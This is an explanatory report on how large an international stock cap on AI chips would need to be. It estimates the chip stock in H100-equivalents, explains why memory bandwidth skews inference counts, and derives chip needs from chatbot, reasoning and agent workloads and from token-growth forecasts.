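# How large an international cap on AI chips would need to be, given forecasts of inference demand

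## What a chip stock cap limits and how many chips exist

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run artificial intelligence models. Most AI chips sit in data centers, in servers wired together so that thousands of chips can work on one job. Training creates or improves a model. The chips process very large amounts of text or other data and gradually adjust the billions of numbers (parameters) that determine the model's output. Inference runs a finished model to answer a request or do a task. A language model does this one token (a short word or part of one) at a time, and every token takes some chip time. A training run ends, but inference continues for as long as people use the model, and it grows with the number of users and how much each of them asks for.

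A stock cap is an agreed upper limit on the AI chip capacity that the world, or each country, may hold at one time. The usual reason for wanting one is the worry that somebody with enough chips could train a system too dangerous to control. But most AI chips can be used both to train models and to run them (inference), so a cap also limits how much AI people can use. How large the cap would have to be to leave room for that use depends first on what it limits and how much of that already exists.

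### Stock, production and use

A stock limit is easy to confuse with a limit on production, which applies to the chips that factories deliver in a year. Simple bookkeeping connects the two:

stock at the end of the year = stock at the start + chips delivered − chips retired

A production limit slows the growth of the chip stock, which can continue until old chips wear out as fast as new ones arrive. A stock limit stops growth at a set level, after which every new chip has to replace an old one.

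A limit on use forbids particular activities, such as training runs above a certain size, without capping either quantity. US export law already has a national rule of this type, which bars shipping certain chips to China if the buyer will put them in a "supercomputer" above a performance threshold. In 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US policy group, examined an order by three Chinese companies for about 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20 chips. It calculated that the buyers could stay under the threshold only by spreading the chips over some 500 data centers, with fewer than about 2,700 chips in each. IFP thought this very unlikely because AI data centers gain so much from scale. Inspectors checking a use limit have to know what the chips are doing for years after the sale, while those checking a stock cap have to find the chips.

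### The diplomatic position in December 2026

No international stock cap appears to be in force, and public accounts of the talks between the United States and China give no sign that one is being negotiated, though private discussions could go further.

In late September 2026 the White House said that the United States and China had set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the Trump administration's name for AI) to exchange views on risks and benefits, along with a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, prints this alongside the Chinese State Council's version, which has the same content but uses the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither passage mentions a quantity of chips. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

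The November meetings clarified some of the agenda. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China promised more cooperation on AI in its readout, and the US had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in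 December.

New US restrictions on advanced AI chips came days before the Shenzhen meeting, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists chips and export controls among the disputes that the meeting left open. An export control differs from a cap because one country limits what another may buy without limiting itself. Trump had also said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Any current estimate of a cap's size is therefore for an agreement that neither government has publicly proposed to the other.

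### How many chips exist

Nobody keeps an official register of AI chips. The best public figures are estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. Because chips differ greatly in speed, Epoch counts them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates the total for each type of chip by dividing the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second, as listed on its specification sheet, by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

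The world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates to 8 January 2026. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, and servers and buildings roughly double that. *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled* (Cottier, 2026) puts the stock at 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026.

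Most of the increase from 15 to 20.2 million seems to come from late data on 2025 rather than three months of growth. Cottier's number covers chips sold through the end of 2025, because he assumes that chips take three months to go into operation. The January number came out before the data for 2025 were complete. In the version of Epoch AI's quarterly table generated on 28 January, the fourth-quarter entries for Nvidia and Google stop around the end of October, where the companies' accounts stopped, and the median estimates already add up to about 18 million.

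Epoch estimates that AI chip deliveries have grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales. When deliveries grow at a steady exponential rate, the accumulated stock ends up growing at the same rate. More recent estimates are lower. Epoch estimates that the stock tripled during 2025 and that newly installed capacity was 2.7 times that of 2024. In July 2026, the New York Times cited Epoch for "about 20 million A.I. chips" and an expected doubling roughly every nine months, or about 2.5 times a year (quoted in chipbriefing, *Weekly*, 2026).

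If the March 2026 stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents grows at 3.3 times a year, about 49 million will be operating at the end of December 2026. If it doubles in nine months, the total will be about 40 million. Both figures are extrapolations, and Epoch has not yet published a count that confirms either. Under either estimate, an agreement signed in December that adopted the March figure as "the present stock" would start from at most half of the stock actually operating.

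The same data suggest that the stock would keep growing even if production were frozen. If the stock tripled in 2025, about two thirds of the 20.2 million chips, or 13.5 million, arrived that year. If an agreement then held deliveries at that level, the stock would reach about 34 million after one year and 47 million after two. Under the reasonable assumption that every chip lasts five years, it would level off at around 67 million, more than three times its starting size.

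### How sales become a stock, and what goes missing

*AI Chip Sales Documentation*, by You, Somala and Edelman (2025), describes the method for each chip maker, and a treaty's baseline would probably have to start from something similar. For Nvidia, the largest seller, they take the revenue from computing products that the company reports each quarter, split it among chip models with the help of management's comments to investors, and divide each part by an estimated average price to get the number of chips. They then convert these numbers to H100-equivalents and add them up.

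Estimates of the number of chips depend a good deal on the assumed price. Nvidia's chief executive said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and its close relatives) outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. You et al. attribute about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper, which would mean 5 million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000. They have reasons to think the lower count is more likely, but the gap of 800,000 chips, from one product line and one uncertain price, gives a fair idea of how precise the totals are. Epoch says most of its intervals extend from the median by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. At growth of 3.3 times a year, an error of that size equals about four months of growth.

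Other makers disclose less. For Google, You and colleagues estimate its share of the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies its chips, and divide that by a price estimated from the cost of parts and Broadcom's likely margin. For Amazon, they start with two large data centers that hold about 1.3 million of its Trainium2 chips, judge these to be around half of the total, and estimate 2.5 million overall, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. For Huawei, they rely on outside analysts, whose figures for 2025 range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department, perhaps counting only chips made wholly in China) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis), and settle near the top of that range. This fourfold disagreement about the main Chinese supplier hardly affects a world total, but it matters a lot for a cap by country.

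Some errors make the estimate higher than the number of chips in operation. Epoch counts a chip when the maker delivers it, which can be weeks or months before anyone turns it on, and doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. You et al. put a typical lifespan at three to six years. Retirements barely affect the total while sales grow this fast, because the newest chips make up most of it. They would matter much more under a cap, because the stock would have stopped growing and new chips would mainly replace old ones. Other errors make the estimate lower than the true stock. Epoch leaves out chips from smaller designers, including Meta's and Microsoft's custom chips, as well as finished chips that Nvidia and others hold unsold, which an inspector would presumably want to count.

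A second way to count chips is to find the data centers that hold them. Epoch uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate the capacity of individual sites. In Cottier's comparison, those sites held 5.2 million operating H100-equivalents in March 2026, about 26% of the total inferred from sales. By September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, coverage had risen to an estimated 44%, across 86 sites. That is quick progress for outsiders with no right to inspect the sites, but more than half of the world's stock is still known only from accounts and prices.

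### Who holds the stock

Ownership of AI chips is concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, the five largest American cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had around 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the total. All Chinese companies together had just over 5%, or about 1 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

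These shares count chips by owner, but a cap by country could count them another way, such as by location. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented capacity to the cloud company rather than the renter, so OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the heaviest users, own almost none of the chips in these statistics. Epoch also doesn't break the total down by location. American companies often build data centers abroad, and Chinese companies rent capacity outside China, which a count by owner assigns to the companies they rent from. A Chinese firm could therefore get around a national limit based on ownership by renting, and an American firm could get around one based on location by building in a third country. The agreement would need to specify how chips are counted, since two governments could easily sign the same number with different rules in mind.

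Epoch's figure for China leaves out chips smuggled in despite US export controls. For 2024, Epoch cites a highly uncertain estimate by Grunewald and Fist of more than 100,000 smuggled Nvidia A100s and H100s. Those chips should still be in the world total, under another owner, because Nvidia recorded their sale. If most were H100s, one year of smuggling would add roughly a tenth to China's recorded capacity, which would still be far below that of any of the large American companies.

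### What the cap counts

An agreement could limit the number of chips or their total capacity in H100-equivalents. The two counts are currently close. Epoch's January table contains about 20.7 million physical chips and about 18 million H100-equivalents, so "about 20 million A.I. chips" in a newspaper could mean either. They are close by coincidence, because the many slow chips in the stock offset the fast ones, and this is already changing.

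Between the first quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the number of AI chips sold per quarter rose 55%, from about 1.7 million to 2.7 million, according to sums of Epoch's median estimates. The computing capacity sold per quarter rose more than fourfold, from 0.92 million to 3.9 million H100-equivalents, and the capacity of the average chip rose from 0.53 to 1.44 H100-equivalents. Most of the growth in capacity therefore came from better chips, and a limit on the number of chips would not have restricted that growth.

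The table below compares a cap of 20 million chips with a cap of 20 million H100-equivalents when each is filled with a single model of chip. The conversion rates follow from Epoch AI's table, while the caps and uniform stocks are illustrative assumptions.

| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Capacity of 20 million chips (million H100-equivalents) | Chips allowed under 20 million H100-equivalents (million) |
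|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 6.3 | 63 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 3.0 | 134 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 15 | 26 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1.0 | 20 | 20 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.3 | 47 | 8.6 |
| Nvidia B200 or B300 | 2.5 | 51 | 7.9 |

Under a cap on the number of chips, owners who replace each A100 with a B200 increase their capacity eightfold without breaking the agreement. The capacity allowed under such a cap rises with each chip generation, at a pace that chip designers set. Whether that is a defect depends on what the negotiators want, because it leaves room for growing demand without renegotiation but allows an increase whose size nobody has agreed to. A cap in H100-equivalents keeps the total capacity fixed, so an owner at the limit who installs one B200 has to take two and a half H100s out of service.

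### The H20 and the trouble with counting operations

H100-equivalents measure inference capacity less accurately than training capacity. The unit is based on how fast a chip can calculate, which is usually what limits training. Generating tokens often depends more on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data out of its memory, and the unit doesn't account for this. Epoch AI describes its conversions as approximate and most accurate for training.

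Nvidia's H20 is the clearest case. Nvidia made it for the Chinese market, to fit under American export limits on arithmetic performance, and sold it from early 2024 until the controls tightened in 2025. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch counts an H20 as 0.15 of an H100, which gives about 296 trillion. But the H20's memory is faster, with a usually quoted speed of about 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the standard server version of the H100, a ratio of 1.2. This fits IFP's statement that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference.

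A simplified calculation shows why the H20 can generate tokens faster than the H100. Assume a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte. To produce one token for one user, a chip must read all 70 gigabytes from memory and perform about 140 billion operations, two for each parameter. The H100 needs about 21 milliseconds for the reading and 0.07 milliseconds for the arithmetic, while the H20 needs 17.5 and about 0.5. Reading takes up nearly all of the time on both chips, so the H20 is faster in this case even though its arithmetic is slower.

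When a chip serves many users at once, one pass through the parameters can produce a token for each of them, so the reading time stays the same while the arithmetic grows with each user. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users and 2,100 tokens per second. The H100 overtakes it at about 44 users and can in principle reach about 14,000 tokens per second with 300. An H20 is therefore equivalent to anywhere from 1.2 H100s to 0.15 of one, depending on how many requests the operator can group together. In real systems, the chip must also read a separate record of each user's text so far, and grouping requests does not reduce that reading. Long conversations, and the long intermediate working that some newer models write out before they answer, therefore make memory speed matter more, which favors the H20.

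IFP's 20% is correct for one kind of inference but too generous in general. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which projects the growth of AI computing, takes nearly the opposite view, calling processing performance "a strong proxy for inference compute too". That may be about right for a large provider with many simultaneous users and short texts. It is a poor assumption for a chip as lopsided as the H20, and a cap would give buyers a reason to want such chips.

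A country that has reached its limit in H100-equivalents may exchange each H100 for 6.7 H20s, since the two count the same. On tasks limited by memory, those 6.7 chips produce about eight times as many tokens as the H100. They also cost far more to buy and power, so few would make the trade in an open market. The trade looks better under a binding cap, because permitted capacity is then scarce.

The rate used to convert chips into H100-equivalents already has a large effect on a national baseline. Epoch's table contains about 1.5 million H20s, which add only 0.22 million to China's total of about 1 million H100-equivalents. If each H20 counted as 1.2 H100s, they would add 1.8 million and bring China's total to about 2.6 million. This is not an estimate of China's true share, because a consistent recount would change the figures for every other chip too. Using the same delivery records, American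 negotiators could argue for the higher total and Chinese negotiators for the lower one.

IFP gives a reason to think that undercounting inference chips could matter even if the cap is meant only to restrain training. Developers now use inference inside the training process, to generate synthetic data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. A large stock of chips that are good at generating tokens could therefore help build a better model, even if the chips are slow at conventional training.

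IFP proposed fixing export controls by adding memory bandwidth to the quantities that the rules measure. A cap could do something similar, for instance by counting each chip at whichever of its two ratios to the H100 is higher, arithmetic or bandwidth. The H20 would then count as 1.2 H100s. Chips well suited to serving ordinary users would use up the allowance faster, so the cap would need to be larger to permit the same amount of inference. Nvidia designed the H20 around a published threshold, so negotiators should expect chip designers to do the same with any unit they adopt, and would need a way to revise it.

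## What inference demand is and what drives it

Inference demand is the amount of inference that users would buy in a given period at a given price. It is separate from the amount an allowance permits, which depends on the choice of unit. An estimate of demand has to specify a price. Suppose a company would pay up to $10 to have a model review each of its 1,000 contracts, and up to 50 cents for each of its 100,000 emails. It would buy 1,000 reviews at $1 per document and 101,000 at 25 cents.

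The same is true of chips. People want them only for the work they do, so the relevant price is the rent for one H100-equivalent for one hour. Epoch AI puts this at roughly $1.95 for Anthropic in 2024. A forecast that the world will want 100 million H100-equivalents in some future year assumes a rental price, even if the forecaster doesn't state it. The natural price to use when sizing a cap is what chips would rent for without one, because the aim is to find out how much use the cap would prevent.

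### Use, need and plans

Companies can count the tokens they serve, but that count equals demand only if everyone willing to pay the going price gets served. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 stock-market filing that "customer demand exceeds available compute", as quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Anthropic was selling shares and so had an obvious reason to say this, but its spending is stronger evidence. In the third quarter of 2026 it used $5.0 billion of computing capacity under short-term contracts, which cost it significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). That equals about half of its $9.9 billion bill for computing and infrastructure in the quarter.

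When chips are short, providers can ration them through usage limits or slower service, or they can raise prices. Rationing keeps observed use below demand at the current price. Raising prices closes that gap by reducing demand, so users buy less than they would have at the old price. Chip rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so even perfect records of use in 2026 would understate what people would have bought at 2025 prices.

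Revenue is an even worse guide to inference demand. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, while its cost of serving customers was only 2.3 times as high. Inferring chip use from revenue would have overestimated the growth in serving costs by a factor of about six.

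Need is different from demand. A rural clinic might benefit greatly from a model that reads X-rays but be unable to pay for it, so the clinic adds to need but not to demand. Demand does include a thousand joke pictures that someone pays for. A government can reasonably decide that a cap should leave room for the clinic, but it should add that room on top of the demand estimate, as a policy choice.

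Planned purchases are the easiest to mistake for demand, because companies publish them as large, exact numbers. By early November 2026, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases of about $895.4 billion, nearly all of them for computing, according to Rijo. About half is due before December 2030. The money will pay for both training and inference, and Anthropic can cancel some of the commitments. Either side can cancel its contract with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027, Tom's Hardware reports. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its commitments reflect what its managers expect customers to want.

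### From tasks to chips

The step from use to chips is a multiplication followed by a division:

computation per day = users × tasks per user × tokens per task × operations per token

chips = computation per day ÷ (operations per second of one chip × share of that speed actually used × 86,400 seconds)

A chip's specification gives the speed it could reach if it never had to wait for data, but generating tokens involves a lot of waiting for memory. Somala, in *Ban the H20*, says that chips typically reach only about 10% of their specified arithmetic speed when generating tokens, against 30–50% in training. Reading a prompt is more efficient than writing an answer because the chip can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel.

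The following example applies the chain to a chatbot service, using illustrative round numbers to keep the steps easy to follow.

| Term | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 billion | Estimate, roughly OpenAI's worldwide user base |
| Tasks per user per day | 10 | Assumed |
| Tokens read per task | 2,000 | Assumed |
| Tokens written per task | 500 | Assumed |
| Operations per token | 200 billion | Assumed (two for each of 100 billion parameters) |
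| Speed of one H100 | 1,979 trillion operations per second | Manufacturer's specification |
| Share of speed used when writing | 10% | Estimate from Somala |
| Share of speed used when reading | 40% | Assumed, from Somala's range for training |
| Average load, as a share of peak capacity | 50% | Assumed |

With these values, reading a token takes a quarter as much chip time as writing one. The 2,000 tokens read count as 500 written ones, so a task takes as much chip time as writing 1,000 tokens. Ten billion tasks a day are equivalent to writing 10 trillion tokens. An H100 running at 10% of its peak speed performs 198 trillion operations per second, enough to write about 990 tokens per second, or 85 million per day. Dividing 10 trillion by 85 million gives about 117,000 chips.

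A provider has to own more chips than that because usage varies through the day and it needs enough for the busy hours. At an average load of 50%, the service needs about 234,000 H100-equivalents.

OpenAI provides a rough check on the example. It had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million) and served around one billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If about half of that capacity ran inference, OpenAI used some 870,000 H100-equivalents for it, nearly four times as many as in the example. The example leaves out images, video and models that generate long reasoning before they answer, and its assumed number of parameters may be too low. Calculations of this kind are uncertain because six of the nine values are assumptions, and if the tasks per user or the operations per token are off by a factor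 of two, so is the answer.

Price affects the first three terms of the chain. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, a task in the example costs about a tenth of a cent in chip time. When the rent goes up, some users drop out, others submit fewer tasks, and providers have a reason to make answers shorter. The chain therefore estimates demand for chips only at the price that produced those three inputs.

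### Why reasoning models and agents use more tokens

Reasoning models and agents use more tokens per task than chatbots. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate working before it answers. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code.

The simplest is hidden working. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens that the user never sees, and each one takes as much chip time as a token of the answer. If the chatbot in the example wrote 3,500 tokens of working before its 500-token answer, it would write eight times as many tokens, but the task would take only 4.5 times as much chip time because the model would still read the prompt only once.

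Agents also repeat the whole process. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI*, describe the loop: the model reasons, asks for a tool, waits, adds the tool's output to its context (the text it works from) and starts again, for tens to thousands of steps. They write the growth of the context as

context at the next step = context now + tokens the model wrote + tokens the tool returned

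An agent that re-reads its full context at every step reads far more than it writes, because the context keeps growing. For example, suppose an agent starts with 4,000 tokens of instructions and works for 20 steps, writing 500 tokens and getting 1,500 back from a tool at each step. It writes 10,000 tokens in total and reads 460,000. Doubling the number of steps to 40 doubles the writing but nearly quadruples the reading.

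Providers avoid most of this by saving the chip's intermediate results for text it has already processed, so each step processes only the new text. The same 20-step agent then processes 32,500 tokens. Saving works less well when an agent pauses for a long time or edits its earlier context, because the provider may have to discard the saved results and process the text again.

A provider or user can also run several attempts at a task in parallel and keep the best one, which multiplies the compute needed by the number of attempts. The table shows how much compute each pattern uses for the example. All the token counts are assumptions.

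| Pattern | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost in written-token equivalents | Multiple of a chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Reasoning model | 2,000 | 4,000 | 4,500 | 4.5 |
| Agent, 20 steps, saved context | 32,500 | 10,000 | 18,125 | 18 |
| Four such agents in parallel | 130,000 | 40,000 | 72,500 | 73 |
| Agent, 20 steps, re-reading everything | 460,000 | 10,000 | 125,000 | 125 |

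*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, June 2025) reports that, in the company's own data, agents typically used about four times as many tokens as chats, and systems of several agents working together used about fifteen times as many. These are averages from one company's products, and they may be out of date because agents have since taken on much longer tasks. Token counts also don't convert directly into chip time unless they separate the tokens a model reads from those it writes. The multiple depends on how long a task people give the agent, so there is no reason to expect a single stable figure.

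Even a small share of agent tasks greatly increases the number of chips a service needs. If one in ten of the example's daily tasks goes to the 20-step agent with saved context, the service needs 634,000 H100-equivalents instead of 234,000, with the same number of users and tasks. The agent tasks occupy two thirds of those chips.

Failed steps further increase an agent's inference demand. Ali and colleagues calculate that if each step of a 50-step task fails 1% of the time and every failure means starting again, the agent does 65% more work than it would without failures. At a 2% failure rate, it does 2.7 times the work. Their formula counts all 50 steps for each failed attempt, which is right if nobody notices the failure until the end. An agent that notices a failure at once and restarts does about 31% more work at a 1% failure rate and 75% more at 2%. If it can resume from the failed step,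 the extra work falls to 1% and 2%, respectively.

### Long contexts and slower chips

Agents probably use chips less efficiently than chatbots do, although the example has so far assumed that the two are equally efficient. To generate tokens, a chip must keep the saved results for each user's context in its memory, so long contexts leave room for fewer users at a time.

Ali and colleagues calculate that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, needs about 160 kilobytes of memory for each token of context. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. The model's parameters take up 70 gigabytes, leaving 570 for context. A chat with 3,000 tokens of context takes half a gigabyte, so the server can handle nearly 1,200 chats at once. An agent with 128,000 tokens takes about 20 gigabytes, so the server can handle 28 such agents at once.

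In each round, the server reads its whole memory once, which takes about 24 milliseconds, and produces one token for each user. It produces about 40 times as many tokens per second for the chats as for the agents. In theory, the chips run at 44% of their arithmetic speed for the chats and 1% for the agents. Real servers fall short of both figures, but the large difference between them is why counting tokens alone can badly underestimate how many chips agents need. Model design can close much of this gap. Somala notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, shrank the saved results by over 90%, which would let the server handle around 280 of the agents instead of 28.

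Customers who pay for speed also raise the number of chips needed per token. Each of an agent's steps has to wait for the one before, so a customer who wants the task finished quickly needs each token quickly. A provider can group the steps of many customers' agents, just as it groups chats, but smaller groups give each customer faster answers. Ali and colleagues treat agent work as if each task ran alone on the hardware, which would use about 0.3% of one H100's arithmetic speed with a 70-billion-parameter model. This seems too pessimistic as a general assumption, because providers can group agents' work and, as Ali and colleagues point out, the operator chooses the group size.

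### Better models and cheaper tokens

Better models also raise the number of tasks worth handing over. An agent that completes each step correctly 99% of the time finishes a 50-step task without error about 61% of the time. At 99.8% per step, it finishes about 90% of the time. If the finished task is worth $20 to a company, and running the agent and checking its work costs $15, the less reliable agent loses about $3 per task on average and the more reliable one gains about $3. This modest improvement in the model would move the whole category of tasks from no use to regular use at the same price per token.

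Anthropic's customer figures fit this account. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that the company had more than 11,900 customers who spent at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, up from more than 950 a year earlier. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, which usually means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. New products and sales efforts must have contributed, so the figures can't isolate the effect of better models, but they suggest that the growth comes largely from more use per customer, which a forecast based on the number of users would miss.

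More reliable models can also use less compute for the same tasks, because they need fewer steps and retries. Greater reliability raises total demand for chips only if new tasks use more compute than is saved on old ones.

Falling computation per token has two opposing effects on demand for chips. If a new model needs half the operations per token, the same tasks need half the chips. But each task also becomes cheaper, so people buy more of them. The net effect depends on how strongly buyers respond to the price. If halving the cost of a task increases the number of tasks by 41%, demand for chips falls by 29%, but if it multiplies the number of tasks by about 2.8, demand rises by 41%.

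The size of the direct effect is uncertain because companies publish prices more readily than the number of operations their models perform. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through "a combination of a lower price and improved efficiency". Somala puts the inference cost of DeepSeek's R1 at about 1/27 of that of OpenAI's o1, though the two companies have different costs and margins. Savings of tens of percent from one model to the next seem well supported, and design changes can bring much larger ones. Users often use the savings to run a larger model or a longer chain of reasoning, so computation per task can rise even as computation per token falls for any given model.

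### How chips divide between customers and development

A cap would apply to all AI chips, but only some of them run inference for customers. Epoch AI estimates that inference used about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025, up from less than half in 2024. The rest went to research and development, which includes training. The estimate leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models through its own cloud. If these add 25% to OpenAI's capacity, which is near the top of the range Epoch considers plausible, inference accounts for about 60% of the combined total.

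Anthropic devotes more to development. It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware attributes at most 27% of that to serving paying customers, at most 7% to free access, and at least 66% to training, research and internal use. The share for paying customers had been up to 44% a year earlier. It fell because spending on development grew about fivefold while the cost of serving customers little more than doubled. These are shares of spending rather than of chips, and some are estimates, but the shift is clear enough to show that gaining customers does not necessarily make inference an AI company's main use of computing.

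Anthropic describes its computing capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". A developer that runs its chips this way can move them between research and serving users within days or hours, depending on where another hour of computing looks more valuable. The split between the two is therefore a business decision at current prices, and it could change quickly under a cap.

The division is much less certain for the world as a whole. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five largest developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That would be 38% of the roughly 16 million in operation worldwide if chips take one quarter to install, or 51% of roughly 12 million if they take two. Epoch AI concludes that the five developers' share was probably under half.

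The rest has many uses. About half of Google's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Google's own Gemini models. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta divided its chips about equally between advanced AI and recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Smaller developers, openly available language models, image and video generators and scientific models use an unknown amount. Recommender systems run inference each time somebody opens an app, so a cap would affect them too, even though forecasts of demand for chatbots and agents leave them out.

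If half of the five developers' chips run inference for customers, that half is about 19% of the world's operating stock at the end of 2025, using the 16 million figure. The 62% of the stock outside these developers could be running almost entirely training, almost entirely inference, or any mix of the two. The world's inference share would then be between about 19% and 81%, and the available figures don't narrow this range much. Anyone who needs a single number could reasonably use half, or about 10 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in operation in March 2026, if they label it as an assumption.

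### Inference inside research and training

Part of the uncertainty comes from how inference is defined. A company's accounts separate serving customers from development, but a chip performs much the same computation whenever a model generates text. Some of the work recorded as training or research is therefore inference in the technical sense.

The clearest case is reinforcement learning, where the model has to write its attempts at a task before it can learn from them. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. But if chips run at 10% of their full speed when writing and 40% when learning, as in the chatbot example, writing takes up about 57% of the chip time. Epoch AI similarly assumes in its cost estimates that chips reach 15–35% of their full speed in pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from existing text, but only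 5–20% in reinforcement learning, because it involves so much inference.

Synthetic data also blurs the line between inference and training. A developer runs a finished model to generate text, then later uses that text to train a new model, possibly on different chips. The generation stage looks the same as serving a customer with a very large order.

Agents that do AI research also run as inference. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express. The chips that generated this code were running inference, but their work would normally count as internal use or research in the accounts. If an outside company paid for the same agent to write the same code, the computation would count as serving a customer.

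An estimate of demand has to use one of the two definitions consistently. Inference for customers stops growing when customers find no more tasks worth paying for. Inference for research depends on what developers can afford and expect to gain, and Somala points out that more capacity lets them run more research agents in parallel. Counting both as "inference demand" would make the cap larger, and the extra capacity would go to the AI development that a cap is usually meant to restrain.

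## Forecasts of inference demand and how far they have missed

Published forecasts rarely include the number of AI chips that inference will need. A negotiator would have to derive it from forecasts of tokens, corporate investment or electricity, or from scenarios that combine them. Many of these forecasts come from organizations with a stake in the answer. The forecasts are easiest to compare as growth factors, where a factor of 2 a year means the quantity doubles every year.

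### Token counts

The largest public counts of tokens processed come from Google. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026), a preprint on whether AI data centers will pay for themselves, collects them with several others. Google processed about 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, 480 trillion a year later, 1.3 quadrillion in October 2025 and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. Monthly volume grew by a factor of 49 in the first year and 6.7 in the second. Growth over the last seven months was equivalent to a factor of 4.7 a year.

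OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, went from 5 trillion tokens a week in spring 2025 to 31 trillion in late May 2026. Matsuoka reports growth of about 30% a quarter for Microsoft, or 2.9 times a year. His reference note for that figure refers to more than 300 customers on track to use a trillion tokens each, so the 30% may be growth in the number of large customers rather than in tokens. Outside trackers put China's use at 180 trillion tokens a day in February 2026, six times the level of mid-2025. China's National Data Administration reported 140 trillion a day for March.

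These counts don't agree well. In May 2026 the investment bank Goldman Sachs forecast that the world's token use would grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, or 2.2-fold a year, to 120 quadrillion a month. That implies a starting point of 5 quadrillion a month, but China's official figure (4.2 quadrillion) and Google's (3.2 quadrillion) already add up to 7.4 quadrillion. Goldman either counts tokens differently or starts too low. If use grows from 7.4 quadrillion to 120 quadrillion a month over the same period, the growth is 2.0-fold a year.

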